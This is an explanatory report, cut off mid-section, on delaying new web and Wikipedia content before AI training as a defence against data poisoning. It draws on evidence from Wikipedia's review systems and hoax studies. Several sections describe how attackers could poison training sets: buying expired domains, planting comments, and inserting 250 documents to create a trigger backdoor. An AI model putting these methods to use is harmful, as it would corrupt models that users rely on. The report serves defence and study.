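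The largest AI companies may not rely on the public dumps. The Wikimedia Foundation sells access to its content through a commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, which named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners in January 2026. The service added "credibility signals" to its data in 2023, according to its release notes. Customers could use these signals to skip a doubtful edit or wait for a better version, but they have to build that rule themselves.

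### When waiting adds risk

Waiting can make a dataset less safe if the developer has not yet downloaded the content. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images later. If a site's owner lets the domain expire in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the developer downloads a different image from the one the list's compilers saw.

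In 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, for $60. Researchers simulated an attack with a larger budget by replacing images in their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each of ten target images. A model trained on this copy gave six of the ten targets the label the researchers had chosen.

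The risk grows with the dataset's age. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, released in 2021, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, someone could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The researchers checked two of the datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

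A checksum for each image would solve this, since a developer could discard any image that no longer matched. Six of the datasets now include them. But websites often resize or recompress images for ordinary reasons, which changes the checksum. One dataset from 2018 contained 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

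The same problem affects a developer who stores web pages, waits, and visits them again before training. If the developer replaces the stored text with whatever is now at the address, they could swap a harmless page for a poisoned one. They would do better to use the second visit only to remove text that has disappeared, and to give any new wording its own probation period. Even then, someone who buys an expired domain could get the previous owner's harmless text removed by leaving the site blank.

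### Planted comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up a very small share of the documents in modern training data. In Dolma 3, an open training collection, it accounts for 0.067% of documents, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted reviewer to detect malicious changes and no agreed correct version to compare them with. Holding back the archive's data would therefore produce no list of corrections to merge. Many websites moderate their own pages, but a deletion shows up in the archive only if the crawler visits again, and the earlier copy stays in the archive.

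A developer could instead accept only claims that appear on many different sites. Carlini and colleagues mention this approach and note that an attacker would then have to poison more sites. That may not cost much, since the order for 13 posts cost $14.

Comment sections let an attacker add text to a site without owning it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They looked at 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced comments in the stored pages with their own short questions and answers. Of these, 71.9% survived when software extracted the plain text from the page. Then they ran the pages through the Dolma 3 filters, which remove badly formed text, pages not in English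 and low-quality writing, and 5.5% passed. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a page picked at random:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is small, but it is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. For an attacker who posts only on pages with a comment section, the first factor drops out and the chance rises to about 4%. Some of those sites will block automated posts, which lowers the chance, but Graf and colleagues could not see this from stored pages. Commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters.

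The filters did little to separate planted comments from real ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Dolma 3's developers built the filters to remove poor writing, so a well-written advertisement can pass. Graf and colleagues also tested having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers do. This removed most gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the misleading claims kept their meaning.

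The HalfLife method measures how much planted text survives filtering and, despite its name, does not take time into account. It counts a comment that a site owner would delete within an hour the same as one that would stay up for years, so it cannot show how many planted comments a hold would stop. To find that out, someone would have to take new comments from one crawl and check how many had been removed from the same pages a week or a month later.

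Graf and colleagues suggest something close to this. A developer could compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag comments that appeared in between, or filter comments by how recent they are. Either method would amount to probation based on the age of an edit. A developer could also remove comment sections, which requires no waiting and seems a sensible first step for news sites and blogs. It would not help on a forum, where the users' posts are the content.

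### How much planted text does it take?

A hold will rarely catch everything, so its value depends on how much harm the documents it misses can do. One kind of attack needs surprisingly few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was responding with gibberish.

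The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models learned it even though they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their data. Developers had tended to assume that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the training set, which would make large models harder to poison. If the attack depends on the number of documents instead, a larger training set gives the attacker more places to put them without raising the number needed.

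A hold that removes most planted documents would therefore make this attack harder but not impossible. If it caught 90% of them, the attacker would need to plant 2,500 to get 250 through. The attacker would have to do ten times the work, and moderators would have ten times as many chances to notice a pattern.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that a commercial model goes through before release. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Also, most manipulators want a chatbot to recommend their product or repeat their story, which is quite different from making it produce gibberish on command.

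Graf and colleagues tested something closer to that. They trained models on comments that favoured one well-known company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model rated a sentence favouring the promoted company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. Then they instruction-tuned the models, training them further on example conversations to turn them from text predictors into assistants. The table shows how much higher the rate of favouring the promoted company was than in a clean model, in percentage points, when planted text made up 0.1% of the training data.

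| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The comments influenced every model, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger ones. This is only partly reassuring, because even the largest of these models is tiny compared with commercial ones, the test used only 20 sentence pairs for each pair of companies, and nobody knows whether the trend continues in larger models. The companies were also famous, so the models had been trained on plenty of other text about them. Graf and colleagues did not test comments about an invented product, for which there would be no other text to offset their influence.

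Before instruction tuning, the results fit the finding that the amount of planted text matters more than its share of the training text. The 65-million-parameter model with a 0.01% share and the 709-million-parameter model with a 0.001% share each trained on about 270,000 tokens of planted text (a token is a word or part of a word). Their scores rose by 9.5 and 11.1 points, respectively, although the larger model trained on about eleven times as much text overall.

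Neither team tested whether 250 comments can poison a model, though Graf and colleagues use that number when they estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. The documents in the backdoor experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about a thirtieth as much planted text as the same number of those documents.

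### Do the months before release already act as a hold?

The usual gap of several months between crawl and release is longer than any hold Carlini and colleagues proposed. By the engineer's count, 77% of reverts happened within 90 days. But the gap helps only developers who go back for those corrections, and the published pipelines discussed here do not include that step.

The filters work on the stored copy of a page, so waiting doesn't make them more effective. In the meantime, only readers and moderators are likely to look at the original page, and they have no particular reason to tell an AI company what they removed.

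Souly and colleagues argue that time favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the planted text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. That is a good argument for using the months before release, but only if someone does the inspection. Testing the model alone may not be enough, since a backdoored model behaves normally until someone enters the trigger.

Wikipedia's page histories would make the inspection mostly automatic. For other sites, the developer could compare the stored page with a later crawl, though a missing page is weak evidence that it was malicious. About 12% of the images in the 2018 dataset had gone offline within five years, and very few of them can have been malicious.

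It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic does any of this, and the open datasets would be easier to study first. Someone could use page histories to count the sentences in the March 2025 Wikimedia snapshot behind the Common Pile that editors removed as vandalism or hoaxes over the following six months. The count would show how much known bad text a six-month hold would have kept out of that dataset.

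## What happened when Wikipedias held edits for review?

Several of Wikipedia's language editions have held new edits for review before showing them to readers, some since 2008. The results are mostly encouraging. Readers saw far fewer bad edits, and the wikis seem to have lost fewer contributors than critics predicted. But the wait for a review ranged from minutes to months, depending largely on whether a wiki had enough volunteers to check the edits.

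### How Flagged Revisions works

Wikipedias hold edits using Flagged Revisions, an add-on to MediaWiki, the program that runs Wikipedia. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, describe how most wikis set it up. When someone without an account changes a date in a German article, for example, MediaWiki saves the edit but marks it as provisional and adds it to a queue. Most readers still see the last approved version, while logged-in users can see the new one.

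A volunteer with review rights then compares the two versions. The reviewer can approve the edit, undo it, or correct it and publish the result. The software does not tell the person who made the edit what happened to it.

Edits by trusted users skip the queue. On German Wikipedia, an account automatically becomes trusted after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with a comment explaining the change. Other wikis set their own thresholds. People who edit without an account can't become trusted.

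One unreviewed edit can hold up every later edit to the same article. Even a trusted editor's update stays hidden from readers, because it builds on text that nobody has approved. The public version can therefore become badly out of date, which matters most for articles about current events.

A wiki can also show everyone the newest version and use the queue only to organise the checking. Edits are then no longer held back, and their review status becomes something closer to a label for readers.

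### English Wikipedia's narrower version

In January 2009, vandals edited the English articles on the US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy to say falsely that both had died. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales urged English Wikipedia to adopt Flagged Revisions. According to *Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024), English Wikipedia's editors decided that they had too few people to check changes to hundreds of thousands of articles. They tried it on selected pages instead, under the name Pending Changes.

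The two-month trial began in June 2010 and ran well past its end date, which annoyed editors who had agreed to a temporary trial. Editors removed the system from all articles in 2011 and discussed it again the following year. The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, reported that participants could support one of three positions: dropping the tool, using it under a draft policy, or using it only after agreeing on a different policy. They decided to bring it back, but kept arguing about the details until 2017.

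Administrators now turn on Pending Changes for one page at a time. Wikipedia's page on pending changes recommends it for rarely edited articles that suddenly attract a lot of disruption from new or unregistered users. The older remedy, semi-protection, stops those users from editing the page at all, so Pending Changes is the more open option. Pending Changes works poorly on busy articles, where edits pile up faster than reviewers can clear them.

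In February 2026, 8,201 reviewers and 822 administrators could approve pending edits. Wikipedia's page on reviewing pending changes describes the job as a "quick check" for vandalism, copyright violations and other obviously inappropriate content, and says that reviewers do not vouch for an edit's correctness. A reviewer could therefore easily approve a plausible but false figure.

### What changed on 17 Wikipedias

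The best measurements come from the 2022 study by Tran and colleagues. Of the 24 language editions that had installed Flagged Revisions, they studied the 17 with enough edits and usable records. For each one they compared the 12 months before adoption with the 12 months after. The model was roughly this:

Y = the wiki's own earlier trend + β₁ × on + β₂ × on × months + error

Here Y is a monthly count, such as the number of edits, and "on" is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards. β₁ measures the immediate change, and β₂ measures how much the monthly trend changed. Because German Wikipedia is much bigger than the Bosnian one, for example, the researchers expressed each count in standard deviations, a measure of how much that wiki's figures usually vary. If a wiki's monthly edits typically vary by about 200, a drop of half a standard deviation is 100 edits.

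The table shows the immediate changes.

| Monthly measure | Users without accounts | First-time registered editors | Returning registered editors | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that readers could see and editors later rejected | −1.78 | −1.76 | −0.35 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| All edits | −0.63 | about 0 | −0.29 | −0.32 |

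The first row measures the system's intended effect, and the drops for new and unregistered users are far too large to be chance. Some drop was almost guaranteed, since readers never see edits that reviewers reject. But the drop would have been much smaller if reviewers had approved everything, so the result shows that they were catching bad edits.

Supporters had also hoped that vandals would stop trying once they could no longer see their edits published right away. The study found little evidence of this. Users without accounts had fewer edits rejected, but they also made fewer edits overall, and the share that editors rejected barely changed. The hold seems to have deterred well-meaning visitors about as much as vandals.

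The paper is inconsistent about how certain that fall in edits is. Running many tests makes a false alarm more likely, so the researchers also applied a stricter threshold of 0.00625, which is the usual 0.05 divided by eight. They write that the fall of 0.63 standard deviations passes only the usual threshold, but their table gives p = 0.003, which passes both. The table is probably right, because a fall of 0.626 with a standard error of 0.209 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

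The researchers then looked at 1,972,861 newcomers who made their first edits in the 90 days before or after adoption, counting each account or internet address as one person. A newcomer "returned" if they started another editing session within 60 days. The model predicts that, before adoption, 67% of registered newcomers whose first edit was never published would return. The researchers reported that this fell by 2% after adoption, while the model's coefficients imply a drop of about one percentage point. For registered newcomers whose first edit was published, the coefficients imply almost no change.

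### How much harm could the study have missed?

The study rules out a collapse in participation but not a moderate loss. In simulations, Tran and colleagues found that their method would detect an immediate change of 0.4 standard deviations at least 80% of the time. Their estimate for all editors was a fall of 0.32, which was not statistically significant, but the method could easily have missed a real fall of that size.

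The trend over the following year is also less reassuring than the immediate change. Total edits fell behind the earlier trend by another 0.064 standard deviations each month, or about 0.77 after a year. The table gives a p-value of 0.062, but its coefficient and standard error imply about 0.02. Neither p-value meets the stricter threshold. Wikipedia as a whole was also losing active editors then, and the study had no comparison group of wikis without Flagged Revisions, so the hold may not have caused the slowdown.

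An average over 17 wikis may hide large differences between them. People who wait two hours for approval probably react differently from people who wait two weeks, and the researchers acknowledge that this variation may explain many of their null results. They did not test whether wikis with longer waits lost more contributors, which would be the most useful finding for anyone choosing a holding time.

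Hungarian Wikipedia later tested the opposite change. On April 9, 2018, it stopped holding edits and began showing readers the newest version of every article. An editor's analysis in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyze effect of huwiki FlaggedRevs configuration change on problematic edits and new user retention* found that edits by users without accounts rose by about 33%. If the switch caused the whole rise, the hold had been preventing about a quarter of the anonymous edits the wiki would otherwise have received.

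The additional edits were mostly good. Software that scores edit quality rated about 35% of anonymous edits as probably damaging, up from 32%. Each month the wiki gained about 2,000 useful anonymous edits, 500 acts of vandalism, and 800 well-meant edits that needed fixing. The analysis found no effect on whether new editors stayed.

This was one wiki, and the number of anonymous editors may have started to rise before the switch. Still, the result fits the 2022 study quite well. In both cases, the hold seems to have reduced casual edits without much effect on retention. Hungarian editors voted to bring the hold back, as Wikimedia Phabricator records, and it returned on December 10, 2020. They had seen how it reduced contributions and apparently thought the protection justified the loss.

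### Why German edits wait minutes and Russian edits wait weeks

The number of reviewers probably matters more than any setting in the software. When Tran and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper, German Wikipedia had 19,994 reviewers, and an edit by someone without an account waited a median of two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about an eighth as many reviewers (2,422), and the median wait was more than 13 days, over 150 times as long.

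A queue can behave this way because small shortages add up. Suppose 100 edits arrive every day and reviewers check 95. After 100 days, 500 edits are waiting, and a new one will wait more than five days. If reviewers could check 105 a day, there would be hardly any queue. A difference of about 10% in capacity can therefore determine whether people on a wiki wait hours or weeks.

In their follow-up study, Tran and colleagues (2024) collected waiting times from 11 language editions. The table shows six of these editions, with long waits converted from hours to larger units.

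| Wikipedia | Median wait | Wait that 5% of edits exceed |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2 hours | 1 day |
| Polish | 2 hours | 2 days |
| Hungarian | 4 hours | 5 days |
| Georgian | 21 hours | 6 days |
| Russian | 14 days | 1 month |
| Ukrainian | 27 days | 5.6 months |

These figures are rough. For example, the Esperanto row lists a median below the 35th percentile, which is impossible. But the gap between Polish and Ukrainian is too large for any plausible error to explain.

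German Wikipedia has since become faster at reviewing edits. On June 29, 2024, its *Page review statistics* (2024) listed 22,025 reviewers and a median wait of 29 minutes for edits by people who were not logged in. The mean was almost 27 hours because a few edits waited much longer, and one in twenty took more than three and a half days. In articles with edits still pending, the oldest had waited nearly 13 days on average.

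One English Wikipedia editor's account of how volunteers work may explain why these edits wait so long. Some people skim recent changes across thousands of pages for obvious vandalism, while others follow a few articles and check every change. If the first group skips an edit because judging it takes some knowledge of the subject, and nobody in the second group follows that article, the edit stays unreviewed. A fixed holding time based on the median would end before anyone had checked these edits.

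The 13-day wait on Russian Wikipedia may not hide edits from readers. In 2014, the site showed readers the newest version by default, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *FlaggedRevs for Norwegian (bokmål) Wikipedia* (2014). If it still does, readers can see an edit while it waits to be checked. If it already did when it adopted the software, the 2022 study counted some Russian edits as hidden when they were not, which would slightly exaggerate the benefit.

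Some smaller wikis asked for the same setting because they could not keep up with their queues. The setting keeps articles from going stale, but it also lets readers see vandalism again and gives volunteers less reason to review edits.

### The halt on new installations

No Wikimedia site has installed Flagged Revisions since 2017, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. This was due more to the software's upkeep and a general impression that it was harmful than to any measurement of harm.

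In May 2014, editors of Norwegian Wikipedia asked for a limited version of Flagged Revisions, close to the one on English Wikipedia, because they were losing patrollers and more vandalism was surviving. Wikimedia Foundation staff first refused, saying that Flagged Revisions put off new users, complicated editing and had damaged the wikis that used it. Editors asked for the data behind this, and Erik Möller of the Foundation then wrote that, as far as he knew, there was very little evidence linking the software to editor activity. He saw much stronger evidence that success depended on a community organised well enough to keep up with its edits, and cited German and Russian Wikipedia as examples.

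Möller came to support the Norwegian plan because it was narrow. In a vote, 16 of 29 editors backed it and another six wanted something stricter. But the review software was never installed there, and by 2017 no new wiki would get it without a strong signal of support from the global community.

According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a volunteer would have needed several hours to configure each new installation of the extension and more time over the following weeks or months to adjust it. The contractors who wrote the code had moved on, and by the time of the 2024 study only one person was maintaining it. MediaWiki's documentation describes the extension as "clunky, complex and not recommended for production use".

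There was much less evidence of harm. A member of the Foundation's moderation tools team told the researchers that he had looked for the numbers behind the decision. His colleagues felt that the system was probably bad, but none of them could cite a figure. The first large study came out five years after the halt and found little of the harm they had assumed.

### Objections to prior review

Many editors opposed the system on principle. Wikipedia had grown by letting anyone change an article and see the result immediately, but Flagged Revisions let only some users publish without approval. After a year's trial, German editors voted 905 to 362 to keep it, though at least ten comments in that survey complained about hierarchy. English editors also worried that reviewers would use their position to impose their preferred wording.

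The hierarchy is a real drawback, though a fairly mild one where most people can earn trusted status by editing. Its severity also depends on the alternative, because a hold restricts newcomers more than open editing does but lets them contribute to pages that semi-protection would close to them.

An administrator on Persian Wikipedia raised another objection, telling Tran and colleagues that the hold "takes away the instant gratification" that keeps volunteers coming back. But in the discussion of the Norwegian request, a German editor who had joined in 2012 recalled feeling reassured that someone would catch any mistakes, and doubted that they would have dared to edit otherwise. The Hungarian figures suggest that disappointment at the wait is more common among casual visitors, while the small change in return rates suggests that it seldom decides whether a newcomer stays.

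The most important objection for AI systems is that reviewers never agreed on what they were checking. German reviewers were instructed to look for obvious vandalism, but some editors wanted a guarantee that the article was correct, and a Polish moderator said some colleagues used the tool to demand better writing. One English editor asked whether a reviewer who sees a scandalous claim cited to an offline book should check that the book exists.

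English Wikipedia settled on the quick check, which is probably the only standard that volunteers can apply at this speed. It catches vandalism that any reader would have recognised anyway, but misses careful falsehoods that readers would believe. A manipulator who wants a chatbot to repeat a claim has every reason to write a careful falsehood.

### What carries over to AI systems

The most useful part of the design is that readers always have a version of the page to read while an edit waits. If an AI system already has a copy of a page, it could likewise answer from the last checked version until someone has checked the new wording. This would not help with entirely new pages, which have no earlier version. Wikipedia has separate procedures for new articles.

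Wikipedia's holds do not automatically protect AI systems. According to Wikipedia's page on pending changes caveats, the interface through which search engines fetch English articles always returns the newest version, approved or not. An AI company that gets its text the same way could therefore repeat a false sentence that Wikipedia is hiding from its readers.

On wikis that use Flagged Revisions, developers could easily train on the last approved version of each article by using public files that record which versions reviewers approved. Tran and colleagues built their dataset from these files. On German Wikipedia, the approved versions would be nearly as up to date as the latest ones, since only 7,579 of its 2.9 million reviewed articles (about 0.26%) had changes waiting for review in June 2024.

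The findings about discouraged contributors apply less well to AI systems. Wikipedia keeps a held edit from the public, but a web page held by an AI company can still be read by its usual visitors. Most people who post would therefore not notice the hold, though businesses that depend on chatbots to send them customers would.

The biggest difference is that Wikipedia has people reading the queue, while nobody does this for the web as a whole. German Wikipedia needs some 22,000 volunteers with review rights to keep one encyclopedia in one language up to date, and they do it because they care about it. The pilot with Cloudflare alone helped OpenAI find hundreds of millions of new pages. At one minute per page, reviewing 100 million pages would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 800 people working full time for a year.

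An AI company that held everything would soon have a queue like the Ukrainian Wikipedia's, and would have to decide what to do with pages nobody had checked by the deadline. Releasing them would make the hold only a delay, while continuing to hold them would shut out most of the new web. The English Wikipedia's approach looks easier to copy. The company could hold changes only on pages where it had noticed a burst of suspicious edits, and keep the list short enough for its staff to read.

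## How does English Wikipedia treat new articles, and which hoaxes get past it?

English Wikipedia keeps a new article out of search engines until a volunteer has reviewed it or 90 days have passed, whichever comes first. Anyone with the link can read the article in the meantime. This is the closest existing case of a probation period aimed at machines.

### Ninety days out of search results

The rule began as a 2012 proposal. Search engines were listing new articles before anyone had checked them, and Wikipedia's record of the discussion mentions the risk of copyright violations and defamatory attack pages. Editors decided to hide each new article from search engines until a reviewer accepted it, however long that took. The version Wikimedia introduced in 2016 hid unreviewed articles for only 90 days because everyone assumed volunteers would review every article within that time, according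 to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Extend PageTriageMaxAge (noindex) for unpatrolled articles at enwiki*. The limit was still 90 days in June 2025, according to Wikipedia's page *Controlling search engine indexing*.

The exclusion works through a noindex tag, a line in the page's code requesting that search engines not list the page. Google has to crawl the page to find the tag, and then drops the page from its results, according to *Block Search indexing with noindex*. The tag disappears after the 90 days even if nobody has reviewed the article. An unreviewed article stays in the reviewers' queue, but search engines can now list it.

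In 2022 the reviewers asked Wikimedia to remove the limit because they had 14,000 articles waiting and could no longer review them within 90 days. About 750 people had the right to review, but one long-time reviewer estimated that only half had ever used it and that about 100 did most of the reviewing.

Ryan Kaldari, a Wikimedia developer, objected that an article might then take a year to become truly live, which would discourage honest contributors. He also thought the limit did less harm than it seemed to. Editors usually delete vandalism and attack pages within days, and people outside the review system had already cleaned up or tagged problems in nearly all the older unreviewed articles he looked at.

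Another participant pointed out that an approved article might stay missing from Google's results for up to three more months, because Google rarely revisits a page it has found to be excluded. Websites that copy Wikipedia can also remove the tag and take the original's place in search results. He admitted that nobody outside Google could measure these effects. By late October 2022 volunteers had cut the queue to 142 articles, and the reviewers later gave up on the request.

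### Do AI crawlers obey the tag?

Google's AI features draw only on pages in its Search index, so an article with the tag should not appear in them. It is unclear whether other AI companies leave these articles out, and there seems to be no published test for OpenAI, Anthropic or Perplexity. Compliance is voluntary even for ordinary search engines, and Wikipedia's page on search engine indexing warns that they may ignore the tag.

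The tag also applies only to search listings, so it doesn't stop an AI system from fetching a page live. Training is probably even less protected. MediaWiki adds the tag when it serves the page, so the tag isn't part of the article's text. A developer who trains on Wikipedia's dumps would have to check each article's review status separately to tell which ones are unreviewed.

A researcher could test the search route without planting anything, because Wikipedia's queue always contains new articles on obscure subjects. The researcher could ask several chatbots about a few hundred of these subjects and record which of the articles the answers cite while the tag is still in place. Copies on other sites would complicate the test only for answers that cite a copy.

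### Reviewing new articles and drafts

New Pages Patrol is a group of volunteers who check articles that are already public. According to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page, a reviewer can mark an article as reviewed, flag problems, nominate it for deletion, or move it to draft space, a separate area for unfinished articles. Search engines can't list drafts, so moving an article there replaces its 90-day exclusion from search results with an open-ended one.

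The queue shrinks when volunteers organise a drive and grows back afterwards. Wikipedia's *New pages patrol/Newsletter* (2024) reports that a drive in October 2023 reduced the queue from 11,626 articles to 7,609. By the start of the next drive in January, it had grown to 13,650, or by about 100 articles a day.

More recent counts cover only parts of the queue. Wikipedia's *NPP sorting/STEM* (2026) lists 603 unreviewed articles on science and technology on March 25, 2026. Its *NPP sorting/Culture/Linguistics* (2026) lists 62 on linguistics a month later, including one created 299 days earlier. Some old articles may have re-entered the queue after an editor moved or restored them, so their creation dates can overstate the wait. Still, Wikipedia warns authors that a review may take several months.

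Reviewers don't work through the queue in order, and they tend to approve articles without obvious problems sooner. The articles that the timer releases unreviewed at day 90 therefore probably include a large share that reviewers found doubtful or hard to judge.

Articles for Creation, the other route, is mainly for newer editors and holds each draft out of the encyclopedia until an experienced editor accepts it. After the author submits a draft, the reviewing editor can also decline it with a reason or reject it for good. The author can revise a declined draft and resubmit it. Wikipedia deletes drafts that nobody has edited for six months.

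Editors moved 12,209 drafts into the encyclopedia in 2024 and deleted 104,986, according to *How has the reviewer workload at English Wikipedia's Articles for Creation process* (Samwalton9-WMF, 2025). The ratio had been similar since 2020. Many of the deleted drafts had been abandoned, so the number of deletions doesn't measure how much bad content reviewers stopped.

This queue also grows and shrinks. In spring 2025 it held 2,494 drafts, according to Wikipedia's *Pending AfC submissions*. Reviews were more than three months behind when volunteers announced a backlog drive for June. The drive brought the queue below 500, but it then began to grow again. During an earlier drive, in November 2023, the share of reviews that ended in acceptance rose from about 16% to 31%. Reviewers told Samwalton9-WMF that drives give people the energy to tackle long or complicated drafts, which suggests that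 some good articles wait mainly because they take effort to check.

### The 2017–2018 trial

Until September 2017, anyone with a registered account could publish a new article directly on English Wikipedia. For the next six months, only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could do so. Users who didn't yet qualify and tried to create an article saw a page with a practice area, a list of suggested tasks, and a form for writing a draft.

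The Wikimedia Foundation hired a researcher, Morten Warncke-Wang, to measure the trial's effects. Wikipedia's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report* compares measures from the first two months with the same measures from earlier years. The study had no control group because the rule applied to everyone at once.

Fewer bad articles appeared during the trial. Deletions per day fell significantly, mostly among articles that administrators can delete without a discussion, such as advertisements. Articles by people who could still publish directly were deleted about as often as before. Some of the bad material moved to draft space, where deletions rose slightly. Kudpung (2018) reports in *ACTRIAL wrap-up* that reviewers noticed a large increase in unsuitable new pages after the trial ended. Kudpung had argued for the trial, but the problem shrank when the rule began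 and returned when it ended, which is fairly good evidence that the rule worked.

The drop in reviewers' total workload was less clear. More than 14,000 articles were waiting for New Pages Patrol when the trial started. This backlog shrank considerably, but mainly because of a reviewing drive between mid-December and January. It was fairly stable before and after the drive because reviewers reviewed less when fewer articles came in. Meanwhile, the queue at Articles for Creation grew faster than in any earlier period on record.

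The trial seemed to have little effect on newcomers. About 151,000 people registered each month, 1.7% below the average for 2016 and within the range the researcher had forecast. The share who edited in both their first and fifth weeks was 3.3%, compared with 2.8% in similar periods of 2014 to 2016, though he could not tell whether the trial had caused the rise.

These averages could hide a loss of contributors. About 5,000 accounts registered every day, but the rule affected only people who wanted to write an article straight away. If a few dozen of them gave up each day, the averages would barely change. The report acknowledges that it cannot show when or why promising contributors leave. It also found that only about 1.2% of pages created in draft space were ever published.

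Earlier research gives more reason for concern. infoDOCKET's 2014 summary of Wikimedia's work, *Research Report Looks at Wikipedia Article Creation Trends*, reports that steering newcomers towards drafts appeared to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles they produced, presumably because of the long wait for review. Schneider, Gelley and Halfaker, in *Accept, decline, postpone*, also concluded that prepublication review made newcomers less productive. These findings don't contradict the trial, which measured whether people kept editing and not how many good articles they would have written.

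Editors accepted the cost. In a vote that The Signpost (2018) reports, 88.8% supported making the restriction permanent.

### How long hoaxes last

The best evidence on what a review misses comes from *Disinformation on the Web*, by Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016). They collected 21,218 English Wikipedia articles that an editor had flagged as hoaxes and others had later deleted. For each article, they measured the time from its first review, or patrol, to when an editor flagged it.

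| Time since the first review | Share of hoaxes flagged by then | Share still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% |
| 1 day | 92% | 8% |
| 1 week | 94% | 6% |
| 1 month | 96% | 4% |
| 1 year | about 99% | about 1% |

Most hoaxes were thus found during the review itself or within minutes of it, and about 200 lasted longer than a year. A hoax that got through the first day had a good chance of staying much longer:

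P(lasts another month, given that it lasted a day) ≈ 0.04 ÷ 0.08 = 50%

A hoax that had already survived for some time after review had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, compared with about 1% for one that had just been reviewed. This is probably because the clumsy hoaxes are caught first, which leaves the careful ones, and because fewer people have a reason to doubt an article once a reviewer has passed it.

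These figures suggest that an AI company would gain little by holding new content for extra days after a competent check. A hold that ended one day after the review would have stopped 92 of every 100 hoaxes, and a 30-day hold would have stopped 96. The longer hold would have caught half of the remaining hoaxes, but every honest article would have waited 30 times as long.

The study measures time from an article's review, not from its publication. This made little difference at the time, because volunteers reviewed 80% of new articles within an hour and 95% within a day. With today's queue, it matters a great deal. If a reviewer first opens an article in its fourth month, the 90-day exclusion has ended before the check that used to catch nine in ten hoaxes. The study therefore better supports waiting until someone has checked a page than waiting a fixed number of days.

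The figures also exclude undiscovered hoaxes. When Kumar and colleagues ran their detection program over Wikipedia's full history, it flagged an article about Steve Moertel, a supposed popcorn entrepreneur, that had been online for almost seven years. They counted only articles that were entirely hoaxes, because Wikipedia has no label for a single false sentence in a real article.

Few people read most of these hoaxes. Among those that lasted at least a week, the median hoax got three views a day, though 24 hoaxes got more than 10,000 views in total. Low readership protects human readers better than it protects AI systems, because a chatbot may retrieve a rarely visited article if nothing else covers the subject.

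### What the survivors looked like

Kumar and colleagues picked out 301 "successful" hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. They compared these hoaxes with three other kinds of articles created on the same days.

| | Real articles | Successful hoaxes | Hoaxes caught at review | Real articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 71 | 134 | 105 | 81 |
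| Median links to other Wikipedia articles | 12 | 11 | 0 | 3 |
| Average share of plain text, without links or other formatting | 58% | 71% | 92% | 81% |
| Author had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 60% | 25% |

The successful hoaxes were long and looked like proper Wikipedia articles. The hoaxes that reviewers caught were mostly bare text, and so were the real articles that someone had wrongly flagged. Reviewers seem to have relied heavily on formatting, so they missed carefully made hoaxes and suspected honest beginners who hadn't formatted their articles well.

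Some hoaxers also appear to have planted mentions of their subject in other articles before creating the hoax. Real subjects have usually been mentioned in other articles long before they get their own. But 24% of the successful hoaxes were first mentioned elsewhere on Wikipedia less than an hour before the article appeared, compared with under 5% of real articles. People without accounts added 45% of these first mentions, against 19% for real articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that many of these people were the hoaxers, logged out. Checking the age of each mention would help expose planted ones.

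### People and a classifier

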